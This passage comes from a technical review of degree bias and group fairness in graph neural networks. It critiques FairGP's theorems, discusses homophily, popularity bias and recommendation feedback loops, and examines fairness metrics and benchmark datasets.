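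A more basic problem is that the measure gives better scores when groups are separated. Suppose the eight members of the small network attend with equal weights, either only to their own age group or to all members. As before, the feature is the number of job adverts opened, and the site makes a positive prediction for values of at least 5.

| Attention | ‖s − Âs‖₂ | Younger members' values | Older members' values | ΔSP |
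|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group only | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| All eight members | 1.41 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 |

The measure gives a perfect score to the model with the largest possible group gap and a worse score to the model with no gap. When nodes attend only within groups, Âs equals s, so the attention step fully preserves the sensitive attribute. Luo and colleagues misinterpret the similarity between Âs and s as independence from that attribute.

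Xing and colleagues have a theorem of nearly the same form, with class labels in place of sensitive attributes. A small distance is desirable in their setting because attention within a class makes the classes easier to separate. With sensitive attributes, the same property is a disadvantage if the aim is to keep predictions independent of the group.

Other fairness work uses the opposite criterion. *Fairness-aware Optimal Graph Filter Design* penalizes correlation between the links and the sensitive attribute. This correlation is high when links connect people in the same group. Filters that reduced it lowered the ΔSP of a graph convolutional network on Pokec-z from 6.8 to as little as 1.1 points. *FairSample* (2024) adds links between people from different groups who have the same label, whereas Theorem 1 would favour removing such links. However, *FairGE* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026)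 again measures fairness by similarity to the original sensitive attribute.

### Theorem 2: dividing the network

The softmax function, the rescaling step in the formula above, makes the attention weights in each row sum to one. *FairGP* states that it does the same for each column, but the columns need not sum to one. If all eight members give Ana a weight of 0.3 and everyone else 0.1, each row sums to one, but Ana's column sums to 2.4 and each of the others to 0.8.

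If every column did sum to one, each node would receive the same total attention, so hubs could not dominate in the sense that *FairGP* claims. Theorem 1 is unaffected because its proof uses only the rows.

Theorem 2 is about partitioning, which divides the nodes into clusters and restricts or approximates the attention between them. With Â′ as the new attention matrix and n as the number of nodes, it states that

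| ‖s − Âs‖₂ − ‖s − Â′s‖₂ | ≥ |T − T′| / (2√n).

Here T is the attention that nodes in one cluster give to members of the other group in a different cluster, and T′ is the same quantity after partitioning. The proof relies on the claim that

Σ Â[u,v](s_u − s_v) = 0,

where u ranges over the nodes inside a cluster and v over the nodes outside it.

This is not always true. Suppose the four younger members form one cluster, the four older members form the other, and all attention weights are 1/8. Each of the 16 pairs then adds 1/8, so the sum is 2. The columns also sum to one, so the proof fails even with that assumption.

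The proof does not establish the theorem, even if attention outside the cluster sums to zero over the cluster's nodes. The proof squares each node's total, which combines attention inside and outside its cluster. Squaring creates products of the two parts, and these don't have to cancel when the outside parts sum to zero.

Even if the theorem were true, it would not show that partitioning helps. Its left side is an absolute value, so it gives a minimum size for the change in the distance but not whether the distance rises or falls. *FairGP* still concludes from it that removing all attention between clusters makes the model fairer.

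### Random clusters work as well

The experiments in *FairGP* test the explanation better than the proofs do. Besides their main partitioning method, Luo and colleagues tried Louvain and Leiden, two algorithms that look for densely linked communities, and random clusters. On Pokec-z, with region as the sensitive attribute, ΔSP fell from 2.14 points without partitioning to 0.78 with Louvain, 0.85 with Leiden and 0.71 with random clusters.

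Pokec-z is strongly divided by region, so each of its communities should consist mostly of people from one region. By the reasoning of Theorem 1, such clusters should help much more than random ones, which contain both regions in roughly their overall proportions. Random clusters also contain roughly the overall proportion of hubs. Each hub reaches fewer people, but each person attends to fewer others, so hubs' combined share of attention should stay about the same.

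Yet random clusters had the lowest average ΔSP of the three in all six comparisons, although many of the differences are within the variation between runs. Partitioning narrowed group gaps in nearly every case, but apparently not by protecting people from hubs or from the other group. Another weakness of the comparison is that the transformer without partitioning may never have attended to the whole network at once, because Luo and colleagues trained it on small batches of nodes after it ran out of memory.

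### An explanation through labels

The choice of which label counts as positive is arbitrary. In the Pokec networks, *FairGP* codes one field of work as 0 and combines all the others as 1. Swapping the codes would reverse which group has the higher rate of positive predictions, but the hubs would be the same people. Who gets positive predictions therefore can't depend only on the demographics of the hubs and must also depend on the labels.

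Differences in true labels between groups could produce the pattern even if hubs had no influence on the predictions. According to *FairSample*, the Pokec task is to predict whether a user is a student. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 60% of group B and 40% of group A are students. Suppose also that 10% of students but only 2% of other people are hubs, meaning they have more than 100 links. Group B then has 68 hubs and group A has 52, a ratio of 1.31 to 1. A perfect classifier that ignored the links would predict "student" for 600 people in group B and 400 in group A, a ratio of 1.5 to 1.

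As in the *FairGP* table, the same group is ahead both among hubs and in positive predictions, and its lead is larger in the predictions. In this example, being a student affects both the number of links and the correct prediction. The published totals for Pokec-z don't show whether this happens there, because *Fairness-aware Optimal Graph Filter Design* gives the number of users in each region and the number with each label, but not the number with each label in each region.

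Models that don't use links also have group gaps. *FairSample* tested a neural network that used only the features of each Pokec-z user and was trained with a penalty for unequal predictions. Its average gap was still 3.0 points by region and 2.9 by gender. For the transformer, Luo and colleagues found a smaller gap by region (2.14 points) but one about twice as large by gender (5.84). These comparisons are rough because the two papers use different training settings.

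### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A first step would be to compare each group's true rate of positive labels with its predicted rate. If the two match, the true rates are enough to explain the table. Plotting the total attention each node receives against its degree would show whether hubs get more attention.

To test for a causal effect, researchers could change who the hubs are while keeping the labels fixed. They would choose a hub and an ordinary user with the same label and similar features but from different groups, and swap all their links. Many such swaps would change the group ratio among hubs but not the number of hubs, their labels or label homophily. As a control, researchers could make the same number of swaps between users from the same group. They would then retrain the model on both networks.

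Gender would be a better choice than region for this experiment in Pokec-z. *FairSample* reports that 46% of links join users of the same gender, close to the 50% expected by chance for groups of equal size, so the exchanges would barely affect sensitive homophily. Exchanges based on region would create many links between groups that now hardly mix, and those links could be the cause of any change in the predictions.

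If hubs' demographics affect predictions, the group gap should follow the new ratio among hubs and stay about the same in the control network. If labels and features explain the pattern, the gap should change little in either network. A transformer that isn't given the links would make the same predictions in both networks, since only the links would differ.

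## What happens when the model recommends links or items?

A model that recommends contacts or products can change the network it learns from, because people accept some of the recommendations. Graph neural networks with the symmetric filter tend to give higher scores to links with well-connected nodes, which can then gain more links. This puts a sensitive group at a disadvantage if its members already have fewer links. Simulations show how the disadvantage could grow over time, but the evidence from real platforms is less direct.

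### How groups come to differ in degree

Preferential attachment favours nodes with many links regardless of their group, so by itself it produces hubs but no systematic difference between groups. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, showed how a difference arises when people also prefer their own group and one group is larger. In their model, nodes join a network one at a time, and each newcomer makes m links. It chooses an existing node i with probability proportional to i's degree dᵢ multiplied by h if the two nodes share a group, and by 1 − h if they do not.

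At h = 0.5, group membership does not affect a newcomer's choice. At h = 0.8, a newcomer is four times as likely to choose a member of its own group as an equally well-connected member of the other group. For a large network with a 20% minority, the model's equations give these results:

| Homophily h | Minority's share of all link ends | Minority's share of nodes with more than 10m links |
|---|---|---|
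| 0 | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

At h = 0, every link connects a minority node to a majority node, so the minority has half of all link ends. At h = 0.8, majority newcomers make only 5% of their links with the minority. Minority newcomers do not make up for this. They prefer their own group, but only 44% of their links go to it because most of the well-connected nodes they can choose from belong to the majority. At h = 1, the groups grow as two separate networks and the disadvantage disappears.

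The minority's disadvantage compounds as the network grows, so it is much greater among hubs. If a minority member and a majority member join at the same time and h = 0.8, they have about 6m and 11m links, respectively, once the network has grown a hundredfold. After ten-thousandfold growth, they have about 34m and 123m.

*Visibility of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, compared the model with real networks. Among 280,200 computer scientists, 23% of whom were women, homophily was weak (0.56 for women and 0.57 for men), and women's share of the best-connected authors was close to their share overall. In a citation network of 1,853 physics papers from two subfields, homophily was 0.8 in the smaller subfield and 1 in the larger. The smaller subfield had 38% of the papers but a far smaller share of the best-connected ones.

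*Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to directed links, such as citations and follows. The researchers ranked the nodes of simulated networks with PageRank, which scores nodes by where random walks end up, and with Who-to-Follow, Twitter's algorithm for suggesting accounts. With preferential attachment alone, scores were unequal but the minority had its proportional share of the top ranks. Adding homophily changed that share, and the majority's homophily mattered most. Under PageRank, a minority of 10% generally had less than its proportional share of the top ranks when the majority's homophily was at least 0.7 and no lower than the minority's.

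However, Espín-Noboa and colleagues found that preferential attachment alone best matched the observed PageRank scores for the same physics citations. The two studies differ in whether they use link direction and in how they rank nodes, so a network's group differences may have no single explanation.

A minority can improve its position by linking more within itself when the majority also favors links within itself. In the equations of Karimi and colleagues, raising the minority's homophily from 0.5 to 0.9 increases its share of link ends from 13% to 19% if the majority's homophily is fixed at 0.8. But *Stronger together?* (2024) describes a "homophily trap", in which more ties within a minority reduce its members' opportunities. At a social gathering, for example, people who talk only to members of their own small group have few people to meet.

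### The algorithmic glass ceiling

A group can also be underrepresented among the users with the most links when it is the majority. Stoica and colleagues studied Instagram data from 2014 and 2015, before the site began suggesting accounts. According to The Morning Paper's summary of the study, *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), women were 54% of all users but a smaller share of those with the most links. The study attributes this to men's stronger preference for their own gender, which remained after controlling for how much people posted. The Quint reports that men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, while women were 1.1 times as likely to engage with other women.

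Stoica and colleagues then calculated which accounts two common methods would have recommended. One method follows two random links from the user. The other, the Adamic–Adar index, counts shared contacts and gives more weight to those with few links. Both tend to recommend well-connected accounts because many short paths lead to them. Women's share fell more steeply toward the top of a ranking by recommendations than toward the top of a ranking by connections. NYU Journalism Projects' *How algorithms pick winners and losers* reports that men made up 48% of the most influential 0.1% of users but received 74% of the recommendations in that group.

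The study also proves that, in a growing network, homophily causes the minority's share of links to settle below its share of the population. The share settles lower still when some links come from algorithmic recommendations.

### How link scores depend on degree

*Networked Inequality* asks whether graph convolutional networks have a similar tendency. It studies models that score links by multiplying the two nodes' representations, as in the first section. For nodes i and j in the same group, it derives

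score(i, j) ≈ C √(dᵢdⱼ),

where d counts only links within the group and C is the same for every pair in the group.

With the symmetric filter, the weight of node j's features in node i's representation approaches √(dᵢdⱼ)/Σd as layers are added (see the third section). *Networked Inequality* applies this limit to each group separately, assuming that few links cross between groups and that random walks spread quickly within them. Node i's representation is then roughly √dᵢ times a list of numbers v shared by the whole group. If i and j are in the same group, the dot product of their representations is therefore roughly √dᵢ √dⱼ times the squared length of v.

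With the random-walk filter, the limit does not depend on the node's degree dᵢ, so all nodes in the group have about the same representation and all pairs have about the same score.

Models with two layers are usually far from this limit, and the theorem's error bound is too loose to be useful for them. The bound depends on a number λ between 0 and 1, which is larger when a random walk's position depends on its starting node for more steps. For a two-layer model and a group of 1,000 nodes with equal degrees and features and no links to other groups, the bound allows an error larger than the score itself unless λ is below about 0.02. Even in a random network where every node has 100 links, λ is about 0.2.

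The evidence for the formula therefore comes mainly from experiments on ten networks of citations, co-authors, LastFM users and Twitch gamers. The groups were connected sets of nodes with the same label, such as papers on one topic or users from one country. For four-layer models with the symmetric filter, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.80 to 0.89 on the four citation networks, 0.94 on LastFM and 0.75 to 0.92 on the three Twitch networks. When a small neural network calculated the score instead, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.83 across the ten networks.

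These correlations somewhat overstate the effect of degree. The analysis estimated part of C separately for each group, using the same scores the formula is meant to predict, so differences between groups can contribute to the fit. The formula also can't explain why the models gave negative scores to some pairs in the same group, which seems to happen when the two nodes have dissimilar features.

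For the random-walk filter, the formula predicted individual scores poorly, but scores did not rise with degree, as the theory implies.

### Fairness within a group

*Networked Inequality* illustrates the consequences with an invented network of researchers. Men in computer science have an average of 3 links within the field and women have 1.25. If everyone had exactly their gender's average, links to men would score √(3/1.25), or about 1.55, times as high as links to women. Comparing links within fields with links between fields would miss this difference, so the paper proposes a measure for each group S, here a field, with subgroups T₁ and T₂, here men and women:

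Δ = | average score of pairs (i, j) with i in T₁ − average score of pairs (i, j) with i in T₂ |,

where i and j both belong to S. Δ measures how the model distributes its scores and not whether they are correct. Low-degree nodes can get lower scores even where, as some studies find, they get more accurate link predictions.

The paper's remedy is to add the average Δ over all groups to the training loss, multiplied by a penalty strength. It tested this on three networks:

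- **NBA:** the basketball players from the fourth section, grouped by age, with nationality defining the subgroups.
- **German:** 1,000 bank clients, grouped by whether they are foreign workers, with gender defining the subgroups. The links join clients with similar accounts and are not social ties.
- **DBLP-Fairness:** 14,537 papers on databases or programming languages, with subgroups for papers whose authors are mostly in the United States or mostly in China.

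The table shows results for two-layer models without the penalty and with the strongest penalty tested. AUC is the probability that the model scores a real link higher than a random pair of unlinked nodes.

| Network | Filter | Average Δ, no penalty | Average Δ, penalty | AUC, no penalty | AUC, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | Symmetric | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.752 | 0.753 |
| NBA | Random-walk | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.583 | 0.585 |
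| German | Symmetric | 0.045 | 0.012 | 0.912 | 0.876 |
| German | Random-walk | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.883 | 0.830 |
| DBLP-Fairness | Symmetric | 0.145 | 0.072 | 0.778 | 0.741 |
| DBLP-Fairness | Random-walk | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.758 | 0.715 |

The penalty reduced Δ substantially with the symmetric filter. Switching to the random-walk filter also reduced Δ, but it lowered AUC slightly on two networks and by a large amount on NBA. With the random-walk filter, the penalty made Δ worse on German. The drops in AUC may exaggerate the harm to users, because tests with random unlinked pairs give higher scores to models that recognize well-connected nodes.

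For models that nobody can retrain, *Networked Inequality* suggests dividing each score by a power of √(dᵢdⱼ), but it does not test this.

Small differences in average scores can lead to large differences in who gets recommended. Within a group, the formula ranks a user's possible contacts by degree alone, because the user's own degree multiplies every score equally. Every researcher in the field would then see the same few names at the top, apart from people they already work with. If those names were all men, men would get every recommendation, even though their average score was only 1.55 times as high as women's. Real models also use features, so their lists vary more.

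### Popular items

When a site recommends products, songs or videos, the nodes are users and items, and each link records a purchase or a view. A popular item is a high-degree node, but it doesn't necessarily belong to a sensitive group. Songs, for example, can be grouped by the singer's gender, but favouring popular songs creates a gap between male and female singers only if one group's songs are more popular.

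Chen and colleagues, who ran the Gowalla experiment described in the third section, correct for popularity after training. Their method clusters similar nodes, estimates how much popularity has contributed to each node's representation, and subtracts that contribution.

Islam, Faruk and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering*, instead change the messages during training. Their method, DPAA, multiplies the message between user u and item i by

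1 − cos(u, i),

where cos is the cosine similarity of their representations, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction. The reasoning is that popular items send messages to many users and so become similar to many of them. Suppose an item with 100 links has an average similarity of 0.8 to its users, and an item with 4 links has 0.4. If their representations are equally long, the popular item's messages originally have 25 times the total weight of the other's. The weights of 0.2 and 0.6 reduce this to about 8 times.

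Representations change quickly early in training, so DPAA at first bases its weights mostly on a model trained beforehand, then relies more on the current model as its representations settle. To give more weight to items several links away, it also multiplies messages in later rounds by (l + 1)^η, where l is 0 in the first round and η controls how strong the increase is.

Islam and colleagues tested DPAA on data from a coat shop, the video app Kuaishou (KuaiRec) and Yahoo's music service. Ordinary test data over-represents popular items because users see them more often. These three datasets avoid the problem because their test users rated randomly chosen items or watched nearly every video. The table shows what percentage of the items each user liked appeared in the top 20 recommendations. Popular items are the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the training data, and all others are niche.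 DPAA adds its weights to LightGCN, a standard recommender.

| Dataset | Items | LightGCN | Best competing method | DPAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | Popular | 19.05 | 29.75 | 32.74 |
| Coat | Niche | 0.10 | 10.98 | 12.02 |
| KuaiRec | Popular | 0.42 | 3.31 | 3.60 |
| KuaiRec | Niche | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Yahoo | Popular | 23.41 | 23.83 | 24.67 |
| Yahoo | Niche | 1.01 | 1.85 | 1.91 |

DPAA had the highest score in every row, but its lead over the best competitor was small on Yahoo. On KuaiRec, niche videos remained almost impossible to find, so the doubling from 0.01% to 0.02% has little practical meaning. Islam and colleagues also generated training data with ten levels of popularity bias. DPAA beat all its competitors at every level but one, with larger gains when the bias was severe. When the bias was mild, uncorrected LightGCN often beat most of the other debiasing methods.

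The theoretical argument for DPAA assumes that popular items are more similar to their users than niche items are, which is not always true. On KuaiRec, the less popular half of the videos had higher average similarity than the next quarter, so DPAA would reduce the weight of some of the items it is meant to help. Islam and colleagues reply that this half accounts for only 2.4% of the interactions. High similarity can also mean that the user really likes the item, and reducing its weight then removes useful information.

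Giving later rounds more weight, as DPAA does, can help even though Chen and colleagues found that extra layers favour popular items. They measured which items the model recommended, while the main DPAA results measure how many liked items it found. A model can find more of the niche items people like and still recommend mostly popular ones. The best setting for η varied from 3 on KuaiRec to 0 on Yahoo, where extra weight for later rounds did not help.

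### From recommendations to new links

If people accept recommendations, the new links become training data for the next version of the model. Well-connected people then have higher degrees and get higher scores, which bring them more recommendations. Whether this makes the network more unequal depends on how the site turns scores into recommendations.

| How the new links are divided | Better-connected person | Other person | Ratio |
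|---|---|---|---|
| Before any recommendations | 100 | 4 | 25 |
| In proportion to the scores | 150 | 14 | 11 |
| In proportion to degree | 158 | 6 | 25 |
| All to the person with the higher score | 160 | 4 | 40 |

The first person has 25 times as many links but only five times the score, because scores grow with the square root of degree. If new links were proportional to scores, the ratio between the two people's link counts would fall, although the difference would still grow. A site that shows only the highest-scoring contacts is closer to the last row. Capping how often the site recommends the same person would therefore limit the feedback loop even if the model's scores stayed the same.

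*Link recommendations* (2022) simulates such loops to study how a network's initial homophily affects the long-term visibility of minorities. Simulations can repeat the process many times with and without recommendations, but their results depend on assumptions about which suggestions people accept. In the model by Stoica and colleagues, for example, people always accept suggested links to members of their own group and accept other links only with a fixed probability.

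The Instagram study uses a real network with real gender differences, but the researchers computed the recommendations themselves, and nobody on Instagram saw them. The study shows whom the algorithms would have favoured in 2014 and 2015, but not how Instagram's own suggestions later changed women's share of the best-connected users. The DPAA experiments also use recorded or generated data, so they do not measure how users respond to DPAA's recommendations.

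*Link recommendations* cites observations from two live platforms, Tumblr and Flickr, where recommendations favoured popular and well-connected users. Espín-Noboa and colleagues cite similar findings for Who-to-Follow. These findings support the claim that recommendations help people who already have many links, but they concern popularity, so they do not show that a sensitive group was disadvantaged or that a graph neural network would have the same effect.

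## Which measures detect degree bias, and what does each miss?

Degree bias has no standard measure. Researchers compare losses, accuracies or predictions between nodes of different degrees, and a model can look biased on one measure and fair on another. ΔSP and ΔEO compare sensitive groups without regard to degree, so neither can show whether degree causes a gap between groups. An audit has to compare the groups at similar degrees to find that out.

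### Variance of loss across degrees

Kang and colleagues measured degree bias as the variance of the average loss across degrees. If L(k) is the average loss of all nodes with exactly k links, then

Bias = Var(L(1), L(2), L(3), …),

with one value for each degree that occurs in the network. Every degree counts equally, however many nodes have it. In the following invented test set of 1,000 nodes, a single hub has 50 links.

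| Degree | Nodes | Average loss if the model is right about the hub | Average loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 99 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Variance, degrees weighted equally | | 0.0125 | 0.755 |
| Variance, nodes weighted equally | | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |

One wrong prediction multiplies the measured bias by 60, although nothing has changed for the other 999 nodes. If every node had equal weight, the variance would less than double. In networks with a wide range of degrees, many degrees occur in only one or two nodes, so chance errors on those nodes can dominate the result.

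The variance also doesn't show whether low-degree or high-degree nodes are worse off. In the last column, the hub is worse off than every other node, the opposite of the usual pattern, but the variance indicates more bias. Swapping the losses of nodes with one link and nodes with three would not change the variance.

In *On Generalized Degree Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, Liu, Nguyen and Fang (2023) argue against treating each degree as its own group. They say that groups with few nodes make the results unstable, and that separate groups don't reflect that nodes with similar degrees should have similar advantages.

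### Accuracy gaps between degree groups

The survey by Luo and colleagues lists two measures based on accuracy: the difference between the best and worst groups, and the standard deviation across groups. For the Pubmed scores in the second section, with one group for each degree from one to seven, these are 0.10 and 0.04. The difference between the best and worst groups tends to grow with the number of groups, because extreme scores become more likely by chance. In a group of 14 nodes with a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

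Liu and colleagues avoid very small groups by comparing the fifth of test nodes with the most links to the fifth with the fewest. Their degree version of the equal opportunity gap is

ΔDEO compares how often a model correctly classifies low-degree and high-degree nodes. It takes the absolute difference between the two rates within each true class c, then averages over classes: ΔDEO = average over c of |P(ŷ = c | y = c, low degree) − P(ŷ = c | y = c, high degree)|.

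Hoang and colleagues made the same comparison on the Amazon networks. The comparison leaves out the middle 60% of nodes, and because it uses absolute values, it doesn't show which group does better.

Hubs and low-degree nodes can have the same overall accuracy but a large ΔDEO, which compares their accuracy within each class. This can explain why Subramonian and colleagues found no clear advantage for hubs on the Wikipedia networks chameleon and squirrel, whereas Liu and colleagues report a ΔDEO of 36.1 points on chameleon and 27.0 on squirrel for a graph convolutional network. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of busy pages and 50% of quiet ones among hubs, and the reverse among low-degree pages. If half the pages in each group are busy, both groups have an accuracy of 70%, but ΔDEO is 40 points. The model has learned to associate many links with heavy traffic, which helps it classify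 busy hubs but makes it misclassify more of the quiet ones.

Chance also contributes to ΔDEO. A fifth of Chameleon's 2,277 pages are used for testing, so each degree group has about 91 test pages, or 18 per traffic level if the levels are equally common. At the 62% accuracy in this experiment, a model with no degree bias would still have an expected ΔDEO of about 13 points.

The choice of cut-off also affects the measured bias. When Liu and colleagues compared the top and bottom 30% instead of 20%, ΔDEO fell from 36.1 to 18.0 points on chameleon but rose from 34.1 to 37.9 on EMNLP, a network of papers from a conference on language processing. The ranking of methods can also change. On squirrel, their debiasing method had a slightly lower ΔDEO than an older method, FairWalk, with the 20% groups (16.4 against 17.1), but a higher one with the 30% groups (17.7 against 15.0).

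### Parity when the labels differ

The degree version of statistical parity, ΔDSP, drops the condition on the true label. It compares how often the model predicts each class in the two degree groups, whether or not the predictions are correct. Like ΔSP, it can therefore be high for a perfect model if the true class proportions differ between the groups.

In the EMNLP dataset, for example, links join papers that other papers have cited together, and the task is to predict whether a paper has many citations from outside the conference. A widely cited paper has more chances to be cited alongside others, so degree and label partly measure the same thing. If 60% of the high-degree papers and 15% of the low-degree papers truly have many outside citations, a perfect model would have a ΔDSP of 45 points and a ΔDEO of zero.

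If 15% of low-degree papers and 60% of high-degree papers actually receive many citations, forcing parity would require errors. A model that predicts "many citations" for the same share q of both groups must be wrong about at least |q − 0.15| of the low-degree papers and |0.60 − q| of the high-degree ones. These add up to at least 0.45, so with groups of equal size the overall error rate is at least 22.5%.

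The ordinary graph convolutional network had a ΔDSP of 44.6 points on EMNLP. Real differences in labels may explain some of this gap, but they don't explain all of the model's unequal treatment, because its ΔDEO was 34.1 points. The most accurate of the ten models tested (86.8%) also had the highest ΔDSP (58.2 points), as one would expect if the labels vary with node degree.

Liu and colleagues defend parity by arguing that well-connected pages and papers receive benefits such as traffic and citations partly because of their links, and that a fair model should instead base its predictions on relevance and quality. That aim is reasonable for a model that decides which papers to promote. But the labels in these datasets are actual traffic and citation counts, so the most accurate predictions differ from those that satisfy parity, and ΔDSP cannot distinguish a model's errors from existing inequality.

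### Counting walks instead of links

A node with one link to a hub may receive much more information than a node with one link to an isolated neighbour. To capture this, Liu and colleagues define a generalized degree,

deg_r(i) = entry i of A^r **1**,

where A is the adjacency matrix and **1** is a list of ones. It counts the walks of r steps that start at node i. One-step walks give the ordinary degree, and the number of two-step walks is the sum of the neighbours' degrees. For the small professional network from the first section, the values are as follows.

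| Member | Degree | Two-step walks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 9 |
| Ben, Chloe | 2 | 8 |
| Grace | 2 | 7 |
| Dev, Emma, Farid | 1 | 6 |
| Hugo | 1 | 2 |

Dev and Hugo have the same degree, but Dev's only contact is Ana, so he has three times as many two-step walks.

The generalized degree counts walks rather than distinct nodes, so walks that turn back inflate it. Six of Ana's nine walks return to Ana. In a star with four leaves, the hub and every leaf have four two-step walks each, so all five nodes have the same generalized degree. The measure also doesn't account for whether the nodes where the walks end have useful features.

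Liu and colleagues tested only walks of one and two steps, because most graph neural networks have few layers. Sorting nodes by two-step walks instead of links lowered ΔDEO from 36.1 to 26.9 points on the chameleon dataset, but changed it by less than two points on squirrel and EMNLP.

### Distance from labelled nodes

An apparent effect of degree may really be an effect of distance from the labelled nodes. *Towards Label Position Bias in Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures closeness to these nodes with a label proximity score, which for node i is the sum of the proximities P_ij between i and every labelled node j.

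As a simplified example, let P_ij be the probability that one random step from i ends at j, and suppose the site knows the labels of only Ben and Grace. Each person's score is the sum of P_ij over those two. Hugo scores 1 because his only link is to Grace. Chloe scores 0.5, Ana scores 0.33, and Dev, Emma and Farid score zero. Hugo is therefore closest to the labels despite having a single link.

The paper compared this score with degree and with the shortest distance to a labelled node, dividing nodes into seven groups by each measure. It also tested label propagation, which spreads known labels along links without using features, to rule out differences in the features as an explanation.

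Unlike degree, label proximity changes whenever researchers choose different training nodes. If the site knew Ana's label instead of Ben's and Grace's, the scores of Dev, Emma and Farid would rise from 0 to 1. The score also doesn't depend on what the labels are. Ana is close to both Ben, who is looking for a job, and Grace, who is not, so closeness to labels alone doesn't show which label is correct for her. A thorough audit would record both degree and label proximity, and check whether accuracy still varies with degree among nodes that are equally close to labels.

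### A cross-tabulated audit

Neither ΔSP nor ΔEO shows whether degree causes a gap between sensitive groups. For example, if a model is right about 90% of high-degree people and 70% of low-degree people in both groups, and group A has a larger share of high-degree members than group B, the model will be right more often about group A even though it is equally accurate for both groups at each degree level.

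| | Share of group A | Accuracy in group A | Share of group B | Accuracy in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High degree | 60% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Low degree | 40% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Everyone | 100% | 82% | 100% | 74% |

Accuracy differs by eight points between the groups overall, but not among people of similar degree. The eight-point gap equals the 40-point difference in the groups' shares of high-degree members multiplied by the 20-point difference in accuracy between high-degree and low-degree people.

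Another model might be right about 82% of group A and 74% of group B at every degree. Its totals would match the previous model's, but degree would play no part in the gap. If the table covered only people whose true label is positive, ΔEO would be 0.08 for both models, so ΔEO alone cannot distinguish the two cases. It can also miss a problem entirely. If half of each group are hubs, and one group has 80% accuracy among hubs and 60% among others while the other group has the reverse, both groups have 70% accuracy overall.

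Real models will usually show a mixture. Let p be the share of a group at degree level k, and a the accuracy there. The overall gap then splits exactly into two parts:

gap = Σ (p_A − p_B)(a_A + a_B)/2 + Σ (a_A − a_B)(p_A + p_B)/2,

where both sums run over the degree levels. The first sum reflects differences in degree, and the second reflects unequal accuracy at the same degree. If accuracy in group B were 86% for high-degree and 66% for low-degree members, the overall gap would be 12 points, of which 8 come from degree and 4 from unequal accuracy within degree levels. The same calculation works for rates of positive predictions, but the audit should also list the true rates in each cell, since they may differ.

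Dividing people into only two degree levels, high and low, may be too coarse. If the high-degree members of one group have 200 links on average and those of the other have 20, part of the effect of degree will appear as a difference in accuracy between the groups within that level. Finer levels reduce this problem but leave fewer people in each combination of group and level.

Even a careful table of accuracy by degree and group shows only an association, because degree may be correlated with the actual cause, such as activity on the site or label proximity. Attributing the accuracy gap between groups to degree also does not justify it. If one group has fewer links because of discrimination, a model that is less accurate for low-degree nodes carries that disadvantage into its predictions.

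Group gaps can also arise when degree does not vary at all. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Equipping Federated Graph Neural Networks with Structure-aware Group Fairness*, studied models trained on data that several organizations hold separately. They derived a formula for the correlation between the sensitive attribute and the representations in a network without nonlinear functions. For groups of equal size, the correlation is proportional to

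(μ₀ − μ₁)(H_within − H_between) / σ,

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the groups' feature means, the two H terms are the shares of links within and between groups, and σ is the spread of the representations. As in Kose and Shen's bound, degree can enter only through σ.

### The benchmark datasets

Most studies of group gaps use the same few datasets. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes five of the six in the table, and *FairGP* gives the size of the Pokec networks.

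| Dataset | Nodes | Links | What a link means | Sensitive attribute | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 67,797 | 882,765 | Friendship | Region or gender | Field of work |
| Pokec-n | 66,569 | 729,129 | Friendship | Region or gender | Field of work |
| NBA | 403 | 16,570 | Relationship on Twitter | Nationality | Salary above the median |
| German | 1,000 | 22,242 | Similar bank accounts | Gender | Credit risk |
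| Credit | 30,000 | 137,377 | Similar spending and payments | Age | Default next month |
| Income | 14,821 | 100,483 | Similar features | Race | Income above $50,000 |

Another common dataset, Bail, covers defendants released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with race as the sensitive attribute. Its links join defendants with similar demographics and criminal records.

Researchers created the links in the German, Credit, Income and Bail datasets by comparing people's features. A high-degree customer in Credit is therefore someone whose spending resembles that of many others, which makes them typical rather than popular. A stricter definition of similarity would reduce everyone's degree and could change which customers have the highest degree, even if their behaviour stayed the same. If a model is more accurate for high-degree people in these datasets, the likely reason is that typical cases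 are easier to predict. The result does not show that popular people have an advantage in a social network.

Sensitive homophily also depends partly on how the graph is built. If spending varies with age, linking customers with similar spending will also link people of similar age.

Among these datasets, only the Pokec networks and NBA have links that people made themselves, and NBA is very small. A test set with a quarter of its players has about 100 people, about 27 of them from the smaller nationality group. If a model predicted a high salary for half of the players without regard to nationality, ΔSP would average about nine points by chance. A difference of a few points between methods on NBA is therefore weak evidence that one is fairer than the other.

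### The same baseline with different results

Published gaps are hard to compare even on one dataset. *FairGP* (Luo and colleagues), *Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) and the study by Lu and colleagues all report results on Credit for a graph convolutional network without any fairness correction.

| | Luo and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nodes | 6,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
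| Graph layers | not stated | 1 | 2 |
| Numbers per representation | 16 to 128 | 16 | 256 |
| Extra weight for the rarer class | not stated | not stated | yes |
| Accuracy | 73.9% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| ΔSP | 12.86 | 11.93 | 3.45 |
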